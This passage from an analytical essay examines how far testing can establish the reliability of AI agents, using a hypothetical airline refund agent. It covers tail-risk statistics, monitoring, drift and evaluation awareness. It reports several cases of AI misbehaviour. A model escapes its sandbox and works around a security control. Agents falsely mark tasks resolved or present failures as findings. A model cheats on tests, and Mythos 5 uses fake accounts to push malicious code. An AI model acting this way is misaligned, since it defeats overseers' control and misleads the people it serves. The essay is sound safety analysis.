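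Mitchell and colleagues argue that explanations can mislead and that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule, though they partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The interface study supports them, since its participants became faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate.

The last objection is that human oversight will become obsolete once developers have trained agents to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers. The first and third points are persuasive for current agents. The regulations show that companies must provide oversight, but not that it works.

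None of these replies addresses the strongest alternative to human review, a tested automated check that catches more errors than a clerk does. Such a check doesn't need a perfectly aligned agent or a tireless person. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their own remedies, as a supplement to human review. To show that the person still adds something, they would need to compare the check alone with the check plus a well-supported reviewer.

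### Long runs and large numbers

People can't keep pace with agents if redesigned oversight requires them to watch or approve everything. Two people could watch one agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. by alternating 14 half-hour turns, but a hundred such agents would need two hundred people. If pauses lengthen each refund review from two minutes to five, checking 2,000 refunds a day takes about 167 hours, the work of 21 full-time clerks.

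But oversight doesn't always take more time when a run is longer. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some of their oversight is preventive. They set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent, which can take the same time whether the agent then runs for ten minutes or ten hours. At the airline, one careful decision about which fares the agent may refund covers thousands of cases.

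*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that people oversee changes to the terms of delegation instead of approving individual actions. If a traveller asks an airline's agent to cancel one ticket and it prepares to cancel a group booking, the agent has gone beyond its task, and a clerk should step in. This would require much less human attention, but a program has to detect the change, and the airline would have to measure how often it misses one.

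Showing people an agent's problematic actions also doesn't ensure that they can correct them. In a comparison described in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the method of supervising agents that operate a computer affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold in seconds need automatic responses, and that nobody should build a process that could fail unacceptably unless a reliable response existed. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should do so automatically. The refund agent fits this description well because a program can suspend it at the first sign of trouble, and a clerk can then take half an hour to find out what went wrong. One clerk could also properly review about 100 refunds a day, at five minutes each. The other 1,900 would go through without human review,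 so the airline would still depend on its tests, payment caps and alarms for most of what the agent does.

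## Whether testing can rule out rare, severe failures

An airline that lets 1,900 refunds a day go through without review can cope with small, frequent mistakes because its tests will reveal them. Tail risk, the risk of rare but severe failures, is harder to test for. If the refund agent wiped the booking records once in every 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests would have a 99% chance of missing this failure.

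### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a proportion p of requests and each request is an independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but an agent with a rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials.

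To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would still fail every ten days on average. To show that it fails no more than once a year, the tester would need about 11 million clean trials.

Agent benchmarks are far smaller. The Princeton protocol runs 26 airline tasks five times each, for 130 runs. If an agent broke no rule in any of them, and all 130 runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.3%. If only the 26 tasks were independent, it would be about 11%. An agent with a perfect score that handled 10,000 tasks a day could therefore still fail about 230 times a day under the first assumption, or nearly 1,100 times under the second.

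The higher figure is safer for predicting how the agent will handle new requests. Suppose the agent always mishandles 5% of the kinds of request that travellers make, such as refunds for tickets bought partly with points. A random sample of 26 tasks has about a 26% chance of including none of these, and then repeating the same tasks won't reveal the problem, however many times they are run. If the agent instead failed at random in 5% of all runs, it would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting through 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each) without an error. Repeated runs are therefore good at finding erratic behaviour on tasks already in the sample, but finding other requests that the agent always gets wrong requires new tasks.

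Both bounds also assume that the tasks are a random sample of real requests. But benchmark designers wrote these tasks, so an airline whose travellers ask for different things can't rely on even the 11% bound.

### Lessons from aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. If such a program is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, it must run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. A tester running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. These figures assume that every input has the same chance of causing a failure. If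 that chance changes during a mission, testing takes longer.

Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. The figure of 1.1 million years is for software that receives ten inputs a second. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 1.3 years. A refund agent has some of this advantage, because the airline can simulate many conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct. Grading 300,000 simulated refunds by hand, at two minutes each, would take 10,000 hours.

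An AI judge could grade them much faster, but it might overlook some failures. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same trade-off for conventional software. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt is often whether to trust the testing software and its method of recognising errors.

A company might also try to reach a tiny failure rate by multiplying two larger ones. If the agent makes a severe error in one request out of 1,000, and an automated checker misses one error in 100, the combined rate seems to be 1 in 100,000. This is wrong if the requests that confuse the agent also tend to confuse the checker. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 separately written versions of a program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures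 were independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites similar evidence for agents built on the same model. The airline would therefore need to measure the checker's miss rate on this agent's own severe errors, which are rare by assumption.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the tester's prior beliefs. It showed that if a tester starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run without failure for some period, they should expect a 50% chance that it will run for as long again. After 300,000 refunds without a failure, the airline would have even odds of a first failure within the next 300,000, or 150 days at 2,000 refunds a day. The result assumes a constant failure rate and tests that resemble live use.

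Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the need for long tests. After 40 failures in one military-style command and control system, testing had to last 22 times as long as the estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, it had to last 70 times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later testing finds fewer faults, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

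The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far they would have to drive to prove their safety. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
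|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo has logged more than 220 million driverless miles, which would fall short of the 275 million needed even if nobody had died.

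In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, Strigini defends this conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence and the cars and their use stay the same. People who want to prove reliability with fewer trials therefore look for additional evidence or for ways to learn more from each trial.

### Making rare failures more common

Manufacturers can estimate whether a part will last ten years without testing it for that long. They run it hotter or under a heavier load, then use a known relationship between stress and wear to calculate its lifetime under normal use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes equivalent tests for AI, including heavier use, adversarial inputs and deliberately introduced errors.

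Littlewood and Strigini regarded stress testing as a way to find faults in software, but doubted that it could be used to estimate failure rates. A program usually fails because of a particular combination of inputs, and testers often have no single stress that they can increase and then correct for.

The airline can sometimes make the correction itself. Suppose it tests 10,000 attempts at fraud and the agent makes a severe error in 20 of them, or one in 500. If one real request in 1,000 is attempted fraud, and nothing else causes this error, the overall rate is one in 500,000. The airline has estimated this rate with only 10,000 tests. However, the estimate depends on how common fraud is, whether real fraudsters use the same tricks, and whether ordinary requests ever cause the error. Testing fraudulent requests can't rule out errors on ordinary ones.

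Language models allow a more exact correction, called importance sampling, because a tester with access to the model can calculate the probability of any given output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it by creating a less safe version of the model and sampling from that version. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 100,000 attempts, and the altered version once in 100. In 10,000 attempts, the altered version produces about 100 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none. The tester weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If every harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original, each counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimate is the correct 1 in 100,000.

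This method fails if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's harmful answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that a few answers can then receive enormous weights and make the estimate useless. The method also gives a probability for only one request at a time, so the airline would still need a representative sample of requests.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. For example, a tester could run 100 prompts, keep the ten with the worst responses, and generate variations on them whose responses are at least as bad. Keeping the worst tenth again would reach behaviour that occurs in about one prompt in 100, and four rounds in total would reach one in 10,000. The method needs no access to the model's internals. In tests on 12 models,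 it estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations.

The method needs a severity score that rises gradually before the failure. Response length works well as a score, but an agent that deletes a database may not show milder misbehaviour on similar requests. The estimated probability also depends on an artificial distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often users will meet the behaviour.

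The newest of these methods, presented in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), samples only from the original model. As the model writes, the method shifts testing effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the rare failure. On several safety tasks, its estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling. Still, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy, and none of these results shows that a company can estimate how often an agent with many tools will cause a catastrophe.

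### Counting earlier evidence

A company usually has some evidence about its agent before testing begins, such as years of records from an earlier version or knowledge of how its developers built the new one. Bayesian statistics allow the company to count this evidence, in the simplest case as extra clean trials. If the airline's previous agent handled 200,000 refunds without a severe failure, and the airline counts all of them towards the new agent, it needs only 100,000 clean trials to reach the same bound of 1 in 100,000.

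Deciding how many of the 200,000 to count is difficult because a new model may fail on requests that the old one handled well. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. If the airline counts only a tenth of the old record, it still needs 280,000 clean trials.

A developer's good reputation provides even less support. Suppose a company has released ten models that all turned out to be safe enough. If the tester starts with no opinion about the company's methods, the chance that the next model is also safe enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves about an 8% chance that the model is unsafe, which is far too high if it could cause a catastrophe.

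Test results also do little to correct a belief that was too optimistic from the start. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a tester wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The tester can reach that conclusion only by practically believing it before the test.

Strong prior beliefs are more reasonable for simple software. The rule that blocks refunds above $500 may take only a few lines of code, and an engineer can inspect every path through it, which nobody can do with a large language model. The Bayesian argument therefore gives the airline more reason to trust its payment cap than to trust its agent without one.

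### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Ordinary tests record only whether an agent failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a harmful response. A request that fails in one run out of 1,000 is a warning, even though a single run would almost certainly look fine.

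Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in live use.

Suppose the airline tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% each have at least a 0.1% chance of leading to an improper refund, and the single riskiest has a 1% chance. If p is the chance of an improper refund, −ln p is about 6.9 for the riskiest of 100 requests and 4.6 for the riskiest of 1,000, so it falls by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 3.1 for the riskiest of 10,000 and 2.0 for the riskiest of 100,000. The airline should then expect at least one request out of 100,000 to have about a 13% chance of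 leading to an improper refund, though no test request had more than a 1% chance.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the riskiest test request had a 0.5% chance of failure instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 requests would drop from 13% to about 4%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend heavily on which requests are in the test set.

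The main tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behaviour.

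Another experiment tested forecasts of harmful choices, such as a model avoiding its own shutdown. The forecasts had an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had made the model favour the harmful choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so its results are weak evidence of how well forecasts would work for an agent that takes real actions.

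The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as live ones and that the straight-line trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, and did not study users who change their behaviour in response to the model. A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide which weakness to fix first, but it is too rough to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion requests.

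OpenAI's more recent method estimates failure rates by direct sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

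The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would secretly use a browser tool as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the real figure was 35.2. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. But overall, the simulation's estimates of the rates were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one.

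This is good evidence about fairly common failures, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The company therefore still uses adversarial tests and analyses aimed at rare failures.

### Learning from limited deployment

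If a claim needs more trials than anyone can run before release, much of the evidence has to come from live use, even though that evidence was needed to decide whether live use is safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes this circular problem for driverless cars, whose safety may be impossible to measure accurately until large numbers are on the road. Kalra and Paddock suggest starting with pilot studies and having regulators revise the rules as evidence comes in.

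The airline could do the same with its refund agent, at 2,000 refunds a day:

| Refunds without a severe failure | Time in live use | Upper bound on the failure rate | Severe failures still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None, if all are tests | 1 in 1,000 | Two a day |
| 60,000 | 30 days | 1 in 20,000 | One every 10 days |
| 300,000 | 150 days | 1 in 100,000 | One every 50 days |

During these months, the airline doesn't yet know whether severe failures are rare, so it still needs the payment cap, the alarms and the ability to suspend the agent.

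The calculation also requires monitoring, because a refund counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a severe failure. If the airline detects only half of severe failures, it needs 600,000 apparently clean refunds instead of 300,000. Without any monitoring, no number of apparently clean refunds would show that severe failures are rare.

If the airline also changes the underlying model every 90 days, no version handles more than 180,000 refunds, and even a perfect record can't bring the bound below 1 in 60,000 unless some evidence from earlier versions still counts. A company that always wants the newest model may never be able to prove very high reliability.

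Data from live use can also improve forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries to predict how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This would reduce the gap between test queries and real ones, and the airline might learn of the risk before the first severe failure.

### When testing alone is enough

Whether an airline can rely on testing alone depends mostly on what a failure costs. Suppose it handles 2,000 refunds a day and will accept an average loss of up to $100 a day from one kind of failure. By the rule of three, it needs 60 trials without that failure for every dollar that each occurrence costs.

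| Cost of one failure | Example | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | A small overpayment | 1,200 |
| $500 | A full refund to the wrong person | 30,000 |
| $50,000 | A leak of many customers' details | 3 million |
| $10 million | Loss of the booking database | 600 million |

An airline can run 1,200 realistic tests before release, and perhaps 30,000 if it can grade them automatically. If the tests resemble real requests and failures are independent, testing alone may be enough to manage the risk of small overpayments. The airline could accept some test failures, as long as the estimated losses stayed low. The same reasoning applies to an agent that drafts internal notes or sorts messages into folders, because staff can easily undo its mistakes.

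For the booking database, 600 million trials would take more than 800 years of live refunds. An average also understates the harm of such a failure, since a company that loses $10 million in one day may not survive to benefit from the years without one. Small failures can become expensive too if they aren't independent. An agent that misreads a new fare rule might make the same $20 mistake for every traveller on that fare until somebody notices.

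There is no universal failure rate below which testing stops being useful. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that others had wrongly attributed such a threshold to them. How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing a company can afford.

It is often easier to make the agent unable to cause a severe failure than to prove that it almost never will. If the airline removes the agent's permission to delete bookings, it no longer needs that proof. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines did not let designers assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. A plant that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protective systems.

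## Whether test results hold once an agent is in use

A failure rate estimated in testing can be relied on in live use only if the agent gets similar requests and handles them in the same way. Real tasks may differ from those in the test, and real runs may last much longer. The agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The tasks, tools, data or model may also change after the test, which is known as drift.

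### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed.

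In one case, staff had the model compete on a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in the fewest steps. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions instead and posted them to a public website. It took an hour to get past the sandbox restrictions that blocked this, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

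In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security control blocked it, the model worked around the control while reporting its actions to the user.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done and added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

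OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account.

The replay is encouraging but weak evidence. It was small, and OpenAI ran it, graded the results itself and gives no figures. The model didn't always attempt the same action again, partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct each situation perfectly. "Low severity" is also debatable, because in one of the missed cases the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out.

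On the blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but argued that it had fixed only the symptoms, because the model still prioritized finishing its task over respecting its limits. OpenAI resumed using the model with better monitoring. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting instructions was the real cause, and the second case supports his doubt, since the model explicitly described its efforts to get around the control. OpenAI reported some success with both training and monitoring, but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

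OpenAI found the failures by watching the model in use, so the case is strong evidence against switching off monitoring on the basis of test results. It gives much less support to approving each action separately, because OpenAI warns that every step in a long run can look acceptable even if the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Suppose the refund agent owes a traveller $900 and pays it as two refunds of $450 to avoid waiting for a supervisor. A clerk who approves refunds one at a time might allow both, but a monitor that adds up the payments on each booking would detect the split.

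### Longer runs

A long run gives an agent more chances to fail. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action in any hour, it will almost certainly get through a one-hour test without one. In a run of 100 hours, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

If the risk of failure stays constant during a run, a hundred one-hour tests are as likely to reveal a failure as one 100-hour test. But the risk may grow as the run goes on. OpenAI's model needed an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so 200 half-hour tests might have revealed nothing, even though they also add up to 100 hours. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It advises testing over runs as long as the real ones. A company can run many such tests in parallel, but testing an agent that works for a week still takes a week, and someone has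 to review very long records.

A refund conversation takes only a few minutes, so the airline's agent is less likely to stop following its instructions. But after a storm, the airline might give the agent 5,000 requests to work through overnight. The agent would read the instruction to pass refunds above $500 to a supervisor when the run began, and might no longer follow it by request 4,000. The airline could avoid this by restarting the agent for each request, which would make live use resemble the short conversations in the tests.

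### Unrepresentative tasks

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model's score is the share of an employee's grading criteria that its work meets (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that scores 100%, so it would count a score of 65% as a failure.

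Scores on ordinary benchmarks predict performance on real work poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real work. A month earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, although both averaged 65% on the work tasks.

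The October comparison used only 11 tasks, so a single task could move a model's average by up to nine points. If the November comparison was about as small, two unusual tasks could account for the whole 17-point gap. The November comparison is therefore better evidence that an index can hide differences than that Fable 5.2 generally performs better.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance in real work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for them. Real work also requires judgement that many benchmarks don't test. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

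Tests on real work can also justify automation. Epoch removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

An airline that tests a refund agent can correct for some differences between test requests and real ones. Suppose the agent gets 98% of simple requests right and 70% of complicated ones. If 80% of the test requests are simple, it scores 92.4%. After a storm, only 40% of real requests may be simple, and the same agent would get 81.2% right. The airline can calculate this in advance if it can predict the new mix and has a separate score for each kind of request, which it won't have for any kind that never appeared in the test.

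Cheating can also make test scores misleading. An agent that finds the answer by cheating gets credit for a skill it may lack, and in live use the refund agent has no answer key to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to detect cheating in its tests, but warns that the monitor may miss some attempts. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it triggered a security alert.

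#### When the agent finishes the task but fails the user

An agent can also complete its task in a way that the person who assigned it would not accept. *Babysitting AI Agents* catalogues such failures using 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 4,367 described at least one failure, and the paper sorts the failures into 23 types. The most common were continuing to run without making progress (15.4% of reported failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (11.5%) and claiming to have done something the agent hadn't (10.3%).

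Some of these agents would pass a simple test. One user measured a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent learned to mark them as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. The airline could make the same mistake if it scored its refund agent on the number of cases closed.

The posts can't show how often agents fail, because people are more likely to write about unusual or annoying experiences and the collection leaned towards coding communities. The researchers therefore also asked 73 experienced users to rate short descriptions of failures. Users tended to expect the more severe types of failure to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated agents getting past security controls as the most severe. These ratings are opinions about described cases, not measurements of harm, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type.

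The survey also suggests that a company shouldn't rely on complaints to learn about failures. When asked to recall a failure unaided, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one, and together they mentioned only 14 of the 23 types. After reading descriptions of the types, participants reported experiencing all 23 between them. An airline that waits for travellers to complain would probably hear about refused refunds but not about refunds that were too generous.

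### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and good results for one agent may not hold for a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others, all running on the same model. In one experiment, both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

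The experiment forced a choice between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions were to write a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27. Even if the program discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445.

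| Model | Drop in the share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 |

On this task, the more capable models had the largest gaps. But on another task in the study, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so neither a model's capability nor its single-agent results reliably predict how a team of agents will behave.

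Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. A group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable solution was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

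The size of the gap may not be typical, because the researchers chose the sepsis task after earlier work had found a gap there, and all five models came from Anthropic. Even so, if the airline uses one agent to read requests, another to apply the policy and a third to issue payments, it needs to test all three together, because each could pass its own tests while leaving the check of the traveller's identity to another.

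### Evaluation awareness

Testing the right system on the right tasks may not be enough if the agent can tell it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A false impression of good behaviour would matter most in these evaluations.

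The 96% figure shows that this model nearly always considered the possibility of a test when it was taking one of this kind. It doesn't show whether the model was sure, whether it behaved better as a result, or how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. If the model also suspects a test in most live conversations and behaves the same way there as in tests, the test results could still be accurate.

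The more important property is whether a model behaves the same when it believes it is being tested as when it doesn't, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls evaluation invariance. Suppose the refund agent never breaks a rule when it suspects a test, but breaks one in 5% of cases when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 test cases, it breaks a rule in about two of them, or 0.2%. If it suspects a test in 10% of live cases, it breaks a rule in 4.5% of them, more than 20 times as often. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the 0.2% would be a fair estimate for live use.

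The tester in this example could compare the 960 cases in which the agent suspected a test with the 40 in which it didn't. With so few cases in the second group, there is about a 13% chance that the agent breaks no rule in any of them. The comparison also depends on the tester detecting suspicion that the agent doesn't express.

Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for unexpressed suspicion that it was being tested. According to cheema, it found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are closer to evidence of changed behaviour than AISI's 96%, but cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how large the changes were or whether they made the model look safer or less safe. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports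 that AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

#### When a model thinks that real people are simulated

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), it created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

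Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models.

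Dismissing bad behaviour in a test because the model thought nobody was real is therefore risky, since the model may also mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test.

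That difficulty has already led AISI and Anthropic to disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognising the test. An airline choosing a model would want to know which, because only better training would protect its customers.

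#### Testing whether awareness matters

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise when it is being tested could look harmless in tests and behave differently in use. It wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings. With this access, a tester can alter a model's internal activity during a test, as testers did with Mythos Preview. For example, they could weaken signals linked to suspecting a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the original score was misleading; if not, the score is more trustworthy, although the tester may have missed some relevant signals.

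An airline that rents a model usually can't do this, but it can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using real requests instead of invented ones, with names and payment details replaced. Many tests are easy to spot because their details are too tidy or their temptations too obvious. A real traveller might ask about a refund, a lost umbrella and a seat in the same message.

### Drift

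Drift can make even a perfectly accurate test result out of date. For the refund agent, it could come from several directions:

- The airline introduces a new fare, and the agent applies the old rules to it.
- A strike leads thousands of travellers to make a kind of request that used to be rare.
- The booking system starts to show prices without tax, so the agent refunds too little.
- The company that supplies the model replaces it with a newer version.
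- Fraudsters learn which stories the agent believes and use them more often.

The first four can reduce the agent's accuracy within a day, and the airline will often know about the change in advance. Fraud usually grows more slowly and is harder to notice, because no single event prompts anyone to retest the agent.

The kinds of failure that testers need to look for also change. In the Reddit posts analysed in *Babysitting AI Agents*, the share of failures that involved ignoring instructions or agreed plans fell from 31% in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. The share that involved wasted resources or stopping at the wrong time rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. The researchers suggest that models became better at following instructions, so people gave them larger jobs, which left more room for waste. These are shares of complaints, not failure rates, but they suggest that tests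 written in early 2025 would now focus on a problem that users report less often.

### Ongoing performance assessment

Pan, Hong and Xie argue that evidence of reliability expires when operating conditions change. A company finds out whether that has happened through ongoing performance assessment, which has three main parts. Each part can detect changes that the others miss.

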